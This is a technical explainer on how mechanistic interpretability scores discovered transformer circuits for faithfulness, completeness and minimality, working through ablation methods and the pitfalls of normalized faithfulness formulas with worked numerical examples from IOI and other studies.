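# How discovered circuits are scored: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

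## What a circuit is and how it is run on its own

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that accounts for one of the network's behaviours. Circuits are a subject of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, searches the model for the parts that produce it, and claims they are the mechanism. The claim can be wrong because the parts aren't enough to produce the behaviour, others are missing, or some of them do nothing. Researchers check for these errors with scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. All three scores depend on the same kind of experiment, in which researchers disable part of the model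 and measure what the rest can still do.

### The model as a graph

A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, the logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of component take the stream as input and add their output back to it.

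The stream is therefore a running sum of the original token embedding and all the outputs so far, so the model can be represented as a graph. The nodes are the heads, the MLP blocks, the input embedding and the final logits. An edge carries one node's output to another node's input. Since nothing automatically erases a term from the sum, a head in the first layer has an edge to every component in every later layer. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that these long-range connections follow from the addition, although the code never computes them one by one.

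The number of edges grows quickly. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives its edge count as 32,491. Each layer holds 13 nodes (12 heads and an MLP block), so a head in layer l, counting from 0, has 1 + 13l nodes upstream of it, including the input embedding. A head uses its input three times, for the queries and keys that determine which positions it draws on and for the values that it copies, and each use has its own edges. The total consists of 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final logits.

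M is the full model. A circuit C is a subset of M's nodes and edges, and its complement is everything in M that is not in C. Researchers define nodes at different levels of detail. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used attention heads at particular token positions as nodes and left the MLP blocks intact, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses single neurons. A circuit made of edges is more selective than one made of nodes, because it can keep a head's connection to one later component and drop the connection to another.

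### The task: two prompts and a metric

A circuit explains only part of what a model does, so researchers need to define the behaviour it is meant to explain. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The circuit they found contains 26 attention heads.

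A prompt like this, which elicits the behaviour, is the clean prompt. The paired corrupted prompt is a near copy with a different right answer or none. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) replaces it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names.

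The choice of comparison prompt matters because an experiment that compares two prompts can only detect components whose output differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts reveals components that process which politician is named, but misses any that register only that the answer should be a country. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

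The last ingredient is a metric, a number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Three are in common use.

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI prompts. At that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as "John".

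Probability difference suits tasks with many right answers. In the Greater-Than task, any two-digit ending above 41 correctly completes the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The metric is the total probability of the endings 42 to 99 minus the total for 00 to 41.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole output distributions. If P is the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q the circuit's, then

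KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t.

The KL divergence between the full model's and the circuit's output distributions is 0 when they agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.02 and everything else 0.38, while a circuit gives 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69. The ratio of "Mary" to "John" is 30 in both, so the logit difference is also the same, 3.40, and the circuit scores perfectly on that measure. The KL divergence, counting everything else as a single outcome, is about 0.20. This discrepancy matters if the circuit is meant to explain the model's confidence that one of the two names comes next, as well as the choice between them.

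Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because probability can overlook components that push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when metrics disagree, but they warn that if a corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, an intervention that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement.

### What stands in for the missing parts

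To run a circuit alone, an experimenter has to stop the complement from contributing. This is called ablation, and it always requires choosing a replacement value, because even deleting a term from the sum is the same as setting it to zero.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues tried it and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Averaging removes information that varies across those prompts, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps information that stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, and the model needs to detect that repetition to solve the task. An average over IOI sentences would preserve this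 information, so they used reference prompts with three unrelated names instead. They also averaged within each sentence template, because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt, usually the corrupted partner. Its main advantage is that the model does produce such values, whereas an average may be a value it never produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) repeats the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre, where no output falls. The choice of ablation can change a circuit's score considerably.

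### Running the circuit

Conmy and colleagues ran candidate circuits with resample ablation on edges in 2023, and *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to prune edges, still evaluates circuits in the same way. Hanna and colleagues spell out the procedure:

1. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output, z′.
2. Start a run on the clean prompt. At each node v, working from input to output, build the node's input edge by edge:

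   input to v = Σ [ i·z + (1 − i)·z′ ], summed over all edges into v.

Here i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, and z is the current output of the node at the edge's other end. Node v then computes its output from this input with its ordinary weights, and later nodes receive that output as z along circuit edges. At the final node, the metric is computed from the logits.

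In step 2, "current" means that z is the node's output in this run, not in an undisturbed clean run. A node inside the circuit may have received some corrupted inputs, and its output passes their effect on to later nodes.

A made-up model with numbers in place of vectors illustrates this. The input embedding E is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Head A receives E and doubles it. MLP block B outputs the sum of what it receives from E and A. The final node adds the outputs of E, A and B. The circuit is the chain from E to A to B to the final node, leaving out the edges from E to B, from E to the final node, and from A to the final node.

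| Node | Full model, clean prompt | Full model, corrupted prompt | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 + 6 = 9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Final node | 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 |

B outputs 7, a value it has in neither full run, because one of its inputs is clean and the other is corrupted. B receives A's current output of 6, while the final node receives A's stored output of 2.

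If every i is 1, the z′ terms vanish, each node receives its ordinary input, and the result is the full model's 18. If every i is 0, which is the empty circuit, each node receives only corrupted outputs, and the result is the corrupted run's 6, even though the prompt is clean. The circuit's 10 is a third of the way from 6 to 18, and normalized faithfulness is this kind of fraction.

The rule also covers zero and mean ablation, which use zero or the mean in place of z′, although the empty circuit then no longer matches the corrupted run. To ablate a whole node, the experimenter sets i to 0 on all its outgoing edges. An ordinary transformer keeps a single running sum that all components share, but here each node needs its own mixture. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) therefore stores all earlier outputs as a list and adds them up again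 at every node, which uses more memory.

### Where candidate circuits come from

A graph with 32,491 edges has 2^32,491 possible edge sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues searched largely by hand, tracing important heads back from the logits, while later methods automate the search.

Activation patching replaces the output of one node or edge with its value on the other prompt and measures that part's importance by the resulting change in the metric. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output and permanently removes each edge whose removal increases the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the patching effect of all edges at once by multiplying each edge's change from the clean to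 the corrupted input by the gradient of the metric. Hanna and colleagues' integrated-gradient variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, so that an edge can still get a score when the gradient is close to zero at the clean input. Bhaskar and colleagues learn a mask instead. They let each i in the rule above take any value between 0 and 1, train these values so that few edges reproduce the full model's output, and then round them to 0 or 1.

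EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas exact patching needs a pass for every edge. This has let researchers study models larger than GPT-2. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports EAP-IG circuits in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.88 million edges. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a common method is to rank the edges by score and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on prompts not used in the search.

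A high rank is only weak evidence that an edge belongs in the circuit. The fast scores are rough. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in the exact patching effects (R² = 0.27). Mueller and colleagues note that exact patching is also limited, because it tests each edge with all the others intact. A circuit has to work with nearly all other edges ablated at the same time, so the candidate needs to be tested as a whole.

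### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for that test in 2022. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses them, with a fourth heading for the circuit's accuracy when it runs alone. Each answers a different question:

- Faithfulness: does the circuit, on its own, perform the task as the full model does?
- Completeness: does the circuit include everything the full model uses for the task?
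- Minimality: does the task need every part of the circuit?

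## How normalized faithfulness is computed and where the arithmetic fails

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as a plain difference. They wrote F(C) for the average logit difference over IOI prompts when the circuit runs alone and F(M) for the same average in the full model, and scored the circuit by

|F(M) − F(C)|.

This comes to 0.46 for their 26-head circuit, or 13% of the full model's average of 3.56. They therefore reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance.

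A difference of 0.46 is about an eighth of the full model's logit difference on IOI, which is 3.56, but it would be nearly all of the logit difference on a task where the full model's is only 0.5. Dividing by the full model's logit difference corrects for scale. The resulting percentage still assumes that a circuit that explains nothing would have a logit difference of 0, which is often false. Mean ablation leaves constant information in place, which may favour one answer, and a corrupted prompt with a different right answer makes the ablated model favour the wrong one.

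### The ratio

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put a measured baseline into the formula:

faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

Here m is the task metric averaged over the prompts, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. The denominator is the gap in m between the full model and the empty circuit, and the numerator is the part of that gap the circuit recovers. Hanna and colleagues use the same ratio, as do Mueller and colleagues in the MIB benchmark. With resample ablation, m(∅) is the full model's metric on the corrupted prompts.

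The values read as follows:

- At 1, the circuit has the same average metric as the full model.
- At 0, the circuit does no better than the empty circuit.
- Below 0, it does worse than the empty circuit, so the parts it keeps move the output away from the full model's.
- Above 1, it goes further than the full model does. This is normally overshoot, where the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model.

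Mueller and colleagues preferred the ratio to Wang and colleagues' difference because it gives 0 and 1 fixed meanings. Multiplying the metric by a constant or adding a constant to it also leaves the ratio unchanged, so a model with generally larger logits gets no advantage.

Marks and colleagues applied the ratio to circuits made of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. One of their circuits explains how Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, picks the verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Its 86 nodes include both features and error terms for what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. The researchers had set a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough to annotate by hand. Its faithfulness is 0.21, so the algorithm they describe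 from it accounts for about a fifth of the gap.

### What the zero point does to the score

The ratio can also be written as

faithfulness = 1 − ( m(M) − m(C) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) ),

which separates the circuit's shortfall from the gap that divides it. Wang and colleagues' figures imply a circuit average of 3.10. They did not publish an empty-circuit value, so the ones below are invented.

| Empty circuit | Gap | Recovered by the circuit | Faithfulness |
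|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | 3.10 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 2.10 | 0.82 |
| −1 | 4.56 | 4.10 | 0.90 |

The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's in every row. Its score rises as the empty circuit gets worse, because the same shortfall is a smaller part of a larger gap between the full model and the empty circuit. The effect is greatest when the corrupted prompt swaps which name is correct. If "John" is correct on the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit's logit difference may be close to −3.56. The gap is then 7.12 and the IOI circuit scores 0.94. A circuit with no preference between the two names scores 0.5, although it does not perform the task.

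KL divergence has no upper limit, so a value of 0.20 can't be interpreted without knowing the empty circuit's divergence. If the empty circuit's divergence is 4, a circuit that scores 0.20 has recovered most of the output distribution, but if it is 0.25, the circuit has recovered very little. KL divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a circuit is too confident or not confident enough.

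Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer. It runs from 0 to 1, but an uninformative circuit does not score 0. On IOI prompts, picking between the two names at random would match the model half the time. Agreement also doesn't measure how strongly a circuit favors its answer. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of IOI prompts, so a circuit that favored the right name by a logit difference of only 0.1 on every prompt would still agree with the model on 99.3% of them. Both measures have the advantage of not dividing by a gap that can shrink to zero.

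### Small gaps

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 0.30, the empty circuit's is 0.25 and the circuit's is 0.42. The score is

(0.42 − 0.25) / (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.17 / 0.05 = 3.4.

The circuit's metric differs from the full model's by only 0.12, but its score is 3.4, where 1 would be a match. Because the gap between the full model and the empty circuit is only 0.05, every change of 0.01 in the circuit's metric moves the score by 0.2. If a second measurement of the empty circuit gave 0.28 instead of 0.25, the score would rise to 7.

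Wu and Barez (2026) encountered this problem in *Query Circuits*, where they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. With only one question, they could not average over examples to stabilize the denominator. They ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and made the corrupted prompt by replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeping the options. For their worked cases, the metric was the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

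On one marketing question, the metric was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the corrupted prompt and 0.10 for a 5,000-edge circuit, which gives a score of 2.15. The full model slightly disfavours the correct option and the circuit favours it, but this cannot be seen from the score alone.

### Inverted gaps

The full model can also do worse than the empty circuit, which makes the denominator negative. A score of 1 still means the circuit matches the full model, but circuits that perform worse now score higher. For example, if the full model is at 0.2 and the empty circuit is at 0.4, a circuit at 0.1 scores (−0.3)/(−0.2) = 1.5, and a circuit at 0.6 scores 0.2/(−0.2) = −1.

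For example, on another of Wu and Barez's marketing questions, the model's metric was 0.17 with the question and 0.39 without it. This can happen when a model favours an option for its position in the list and that option happens to be correct. A circuit of 250,000 edges had a metric of 0.09 and scored 1.32. The circuit favours the correct answer less than the full model does, so its score above 1 should not be read as overshoot.

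Some strange-looking scores do not come from the denominator. On a third question, the full model's metric was 0.96, the corrupted prompt's was 0.53 and the circuit's was −0.13, for a score of −1.57. The gap of 0.43 between the full model and the corrupted prompt is neither tiny nor inverted. The circuit turned a strong preference for the right answer into a slight preference against it, which a negative score fairly describes. Wu and Barez still include this among their examples of instability, because the model already does well on the corrupted prompt.

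As Wu and Barez added edges to a circuit, its scores on these questions often jumped above 1 or fell below 0, so they could not use the scores to tell when the circuit had begun to reproduce the model's answer. On IOI, the scores mostly stayed between 0 and 1. IOI prompts follow templates, and the corrupted version removes the information that determines the answer, which tends to keep the gap large.

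### Averaging over prompts

With many prompts, a researcher can average the metric first and take one ratio, or take a ratio for each prompt and average those. The results can differ greatly. Suppose the empty circuit is at 0 on two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.0 | 2.45 (mean of ratios) or 0.98 (ratio of means) |

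The ratio of means is a weighted average of the individual ratios, with each prompt weighted by its gap. Prompt 1 has a weight of 4/4.1, or 98%, and prompt 2 has 2%. The mean of ratios weights both prompts equally, so a prompt with a very small gap can determine the result.

Marks and colleagues average the metric over examples before taking the ratio. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, cite this definition but write the formula as a mean of ratios. Two papers can therefore cite the same definition of faithfulness and report different quantities. The mean of ratios can be unstable even over a large sample. Wu and Barez averaged individual scores over 152 astronomy questions, and the average still fluctuated widely as the circuits grew.

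A median is less sensitive to extreme ratios. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other texts, reports the median fraction of the gap that a circuit recovers and checks it with a magnitude-weighted analysis. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the judgment signal. But a median can hide failures. Ratios of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0 have a median of 0.9, although the circuit fails completely on two of the five prompts. The weighted analysis reveals such failures only if they occur on prompts with large gaps.

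Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 2 on each of two prompts, while the circuit scores 4 on one and 0 on the other. The circuit's average is 2, so the ratio of means is a perfect 1, even though the circuit matches the full model on neither prompt. The individual ratios are 2 and 0, so their mean and median are also 1.

Wang and colleagues' difference has the same weakness, because they average before taking the absolute value. Taking the absolute difference on each prompt and then averaging would give 2 in this example, which is as large as the behaviour itself. A score close to 1 on a dataset therefore shows that the averages match, but the individual results are needed to tell whether the circuit follows the model from one prompt to the next.

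### Components that work against the answer

Overshoot can occur even with a large gap and a single prompt. Some components reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves them out will favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. Wang and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that do this and called them Negative Name Mover Heads. Ordinary Name Mover Heads copy the name they attend to into the output, while the negative ones write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help the model hedge, which would reduce the loss from its mistakes in training.

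Suppose the name movers add 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 2, so the full model scores 3. Suppose also that the empty circuit scores 0. A circuit with only the name movers then has a normalized faithfulness of 5/3 = 1.67, and adding the negative heads lowers it to 1. If higher faithfulness counted as better, a researcher would leave out components that the model uses. A third circuit could contain name movers that add only 3 and no negative heads. Its faithfulness would also be 1, because the missing name movers would have added 2 and the missing negative heads would have subtracted 2.

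The IOI results may include such a case. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the negative heads and eight backup heads, which take over name-moving when the main heads are ablated. The simpler circuit came closer to the full model's average, with a faithfulness difference of 0.1 against 0.46 for the fuller circuit. Omissions that cancel each other would explain this, but Wang and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The faithfulness difference is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the simpler circuit ended up above or below the model.

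Whether overshoot is an error depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help the model do a task, and finding all the components that affect its behaviour, including harmful ones. Overshoot is acceptable for the first goal, but for the second it suggests that the circuit is missing components. Their two summary scores, CPR and CMD, measure these goals separately.

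### Scores of 3.48 and 0.07

Some of the most extreme published values come from Hanna and Mueller's study of garden path sentences, which seem at first to have one structure and turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill may be what the politician signed, in which case a comma can follow, or the subject of the next clause, in which case "was" can follow. In "The guitarist knew the song", either a full stop or "was" can follow. Hanna and Mueller used 24 sentences of each type and measured the logit difference between the two continuations.

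They built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and ablated the remaining features by setting them to zero.

| Model | Sentence type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70m | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

All four scores include the effect of some features that aren't counted in the circuit. Many early features only detect particular words, and a detector for a word that occurs in just one sentence has little average effect, so it is left out of the circuit. Hanna and Mueller therefore kept all features switched on in the embedding and layer 0 of Pythia, and in layers 0 to 2 of Gemma. Even with these features on, the Gemma circuit for "knew the song" recovered only 7% of the gap.

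They attribute the 3.48 mainly to missing features that favor the garden path reading, the one a reader tends to adopt first. When they lowered the threshold to admit more features, the score approached 1 slowly and unevenly, as one would expect if features with opposite effects enter the circuit in order of strength, since each new one can raise or lower the score. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to annotate by hand. Because the score moves unevenly, a small circuit could also score 1 by chance while still missing important features that push in each direction.

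The 3.48 could also come from the averaging formula. Hanna and Mueller average ratios over 24 sentences, so a single ratio of 60 among 23 ratios of 1 would give a mean of about 3.5. Small gaps are likely in ambiguous sentences, since the model may have little preference between the readings. The published average is not enough to separate this effect from that of missing features, but the ratio of means for the same sentences would help.

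The features Hanna and Mueller found affected the model's behavior despite their circuits' low faithfulness. In Pythia, they flipped the model's preferred reading by switching on features that detect subjects and switching off ones that detect objects, or the reverse. Changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. Judging by the scores, though, the circuits are far from the whole mechanism.

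### Clipping and reflecting the score

Wu and Barez's remedy is normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF). It starts from the circuit's distance from the full model and ignores the direction:

NDF = 1 − min( | m(M) − m(C) | / | m(M) − m(∅) |, 1 )

This equals 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1), where f is the ordinary ratio. Values of f between 0 and 1 stay as they are. Values between 1 and 2 are reflected around 1, so 1.3 becomes 0.7, and values below 0 or above 2 become 0. CMD adds up the same distance from 1, |1 − f|, over circuit sizes.

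Wu and Barez compute NDF for each question before averaging, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. The circuit at 4 and 0 against a model at 2 and 2 gets an NDF of 0 on both prompts. Their plots also show a steadier rise as circuits grow. But a circuit with an NDF of 0.7 may be too weak or too strong, and one with an NDF of 0 may miss by exactly the gap or by ten times as much.

Small gaps also remain a problem. The circuit that scored 3.4 earlier gets an NDF of 0, although it was only 0.12 from the full model. In the two-prompt example with ratios of 0.9 and 4, the average NDF is 0.45, because a miss of 0.3 on the second prompt removes half the possible score. Clipping keeps one prompt from dominating the average, but that prompt still has the same weight as the others.

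Randomly constructed circuits also have an average NDF above zero. Wu and Barez found that they score about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. On a few questions, such a circuit comes within one gap of the model by chance, and these positive scores raise the average because NDF can't be negative on the other questions.

This floor matters for their main result, that circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges reach an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU. For each circuit, they generated ten candidates, one each from the question and nine paraphrases, and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of ten raises any noisy score. But on the astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 edges, ten times as many as the discovered circuits, so selection alone does not explain the result.

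Wu and Barez also tested whether NDF predicts anything useful. For 32 sentences on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they took the best and worst of ten circuits by NDF, identified gender-related features in each, and set those features to zero. The bias fell by 0.81 logits with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst. This supports using NDF to rank circuits, but they did not test whether it ranks them better than the ordinary ratio does.

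### Declaring a score invalid

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a software library, CircuitKIT, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. CircuitKIT reports the signed ratio without limits, but users can choose to clip it to the range from 0 to 1. If the gap is inverted or smaller than a set value ε, the library returns "invalid" instead of a number. They reason that the metric, not the circuit, causes an inverted gap.

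One of their results shows why they keep the sign. They used edge attribution patching to search for an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B at the level of single neurons, then ran the circuit with everything else set to zero. The full model's logit difference was 1.69 and the circuit's was −0.57, for a score of −0.35. The negative sign shows that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. Clipping would have changed the score to 0, the same as for a circuit with no effect.

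The "invalid" label keeps meaningless numbers out of a table only if ε is large enough. If ε is 0.01, the gap of 0.05 in the earlier example passes and the score is still reported as 3.4. If ε is 0.1, the score is marked invalid. An average that excludes invalid cases describes only the cases in which the model responds strongly to the corruption. An inverted gap can also reflect the model's real behavior, and excluding it removes the cases needed to study why a model does worse with the question than without it.

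CircuitKIT's formula sets its zero point at the full model's result on the corrupted prompt, even when the circuit runs with zero or mean ablation. With those ablations, the empty circuit may not score 0, because ablating every component is different from running the full model on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the metric is 3 on the clean run, 0 on the corrupted run, and −0.6 with every component set to zero. The empty circuit then scores −0.2, and a circuit that scores 0 has already raised the metric by 0.6.

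### A score that depends on sign

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, study attention heads that help models recall facts tied to a year, such as who was president in 2004. They wanted one number in place of separate results for the model and the circuit, and defined a Circuit Reproduction Score (CRS) from 0 to 100. With B for the full model's metric and P for the circuit's,

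CRS = 100 · S · exp( −α · dist(B, P) / |B| ),

where α is 1 by default. S is 1.0 if B and P are both positive, 0.5 if both are negative, 0.8 if only the circuit is positive, and 0.6 if only the full model is. When B is positive and P is at least as large, the score is 100 regardless of the formula.

That last rule hides overshoot, because a circuit with twice the full model's logit difference scores the same as an exact match. The sign factor causes a different problem when the model is wrong. If B is −2 and P is also −2, the circuit reproduces the model perfectly but scores 50. CRS therefore mixes faithfulness with performance on the task.

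It also has no empty-circuit baseline. If the distance is |B − P|, a circuit whose logit difference is almost 0 while the model's is positive scores 100·e⁻¹, or about 37, and a score of 50 requires only 31% of the full model's logit difference. Park and colleagues conclude that their Llama-2 circuits capture the model's knowledge effectively because the average scores, 54.56 for facts that change over time and 67.33 for facts that do not, exceed 50. A single circuit with a score of 54.56 and both values positive would retain about 39% of the logit difference. That is weaker support for their conclusion than a score above 50 appears to be, and without an empty-circuit baseline it is unclear how much of the 39% the circuit contributes.

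The table applies these rules to the IOI circuit (with an invented score of 0 for the empty circuit), the invented small-gap example, and Wu and Barez's three questions. Wu and Barez calculated their ratios from unrounded inputs, so the rounded figures reproduce them only approximately.

| Case | Full model | Empty circuit | Circuit | Ratio | NDF | CircuitKIT | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
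| IOI circuit | 3.56 | 0 | 3.10 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 88 |
| Small gap | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4, or invalid if ε exceeds 0.05 | 100 |
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 | 2.15, or invalid if ε exceeds 0.12 | 2 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 | invalid | 62 |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 | −1.57, or 0 if clipped | 19 |

The rules nearly agree on the IOI circuit, where the gap is large and the circuit performs slightly below the full model. In the small-gap case, the same circuit gets the lowest possible NDF and the highest possible CRS. A reader could compute any of these scores from the three raw values in each row, but couldn't recover those values from any of the scores.

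## How the choice of ablation changes the score

Two researchers can agree on the circuit, the prompts and the formula and still report different scores, because the circuit's metric depends on how they disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested three published circuits to see how much this matters. They identified six choices that an experimenter makes when running a circuit, and found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. Two of those studies illustrate the range:

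| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' IOI test | Conmy and colleagues' ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, whole paths | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | Specified | All |
| Direction | Ablate in a clean run, or restore in a corrupted run | Ablate | Ablate |
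| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement | Complement |

Granularity matters because a circuit keeps everything inside the units it includes. If it includes an attention head, for example, it keeps all of that head's functions, even those unrelated to the task. Similarly, a test that ignores token positions keeps a head running at every position, even though the head may belong to the circuit only at the last one in the prompt.

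The expected result depends on whether the experimenter ablates or restores outputs, and whether they do so in the circuit or its complement. In a clean run, ablating the complement should preserve the behaviour, and ablating the circuit should destroy it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean outputs should bring the behaviour back, while restoring the complement's should not. Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but they are not equivalent, because every later component receives a restored node's clean output, including along connections that the circuit leaves out.

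### Node tests and edge tests

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating only the heads outside the circuit. This left every connection between heads in the circuit active, including those that weren't part of their explanation. For example, the connection from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads stayed active during the test, although the circuit they described doesn't include it.

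Node ablation can hide the effect of missing edges. In the four-node model from the first section, the circuit omits three edges but contains all four nodes, so node ablation removes nothing. The output stays at the full model's 18, and normalized faithfulness is 1, compared with one third under edge ablation.

Edge ablation is stricter than node ablation because it also removes connections between circuit nodes that the circuit doesn't include. This doesn't always lower the score. If one of those connections normally weakens the correct answer, removing it raises the circuit's logit difference, which can then exceed the full model's.

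### Three circuits retested

The IOI circuit did overshoot the full model's logit difference. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a blog post about the same experiments, reports that the circuit recovered close to 150% of it with edge ablation, compared with the published 87%. This percentage is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting an empty-circuit baseline. The full model's average is 3.56, so 150% would be a logit difference of about 5.3. The error would be 1.8, roughly four times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported.

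Miller and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for each prompt, and some values were in the tens of thousands of percent. The median was also well over 100%, so these outliers can't explain the whole change. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the score.

The Docstring circuit explains how a small attention-only transformer fills in the right argument name in a Python function's documentation. With node ablation and resampling, the circuit alone had given the correct answer on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the full model's 56%. When Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's heads only at the token positions it specifies, the score dropped sharply. They infer that the heads also matter at positions the published explanation omits. With edge ablation, replacing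 activations with their means gave much higher scores than resampling, so the original researchers' confidence in the circuit could have depended on which method they used.

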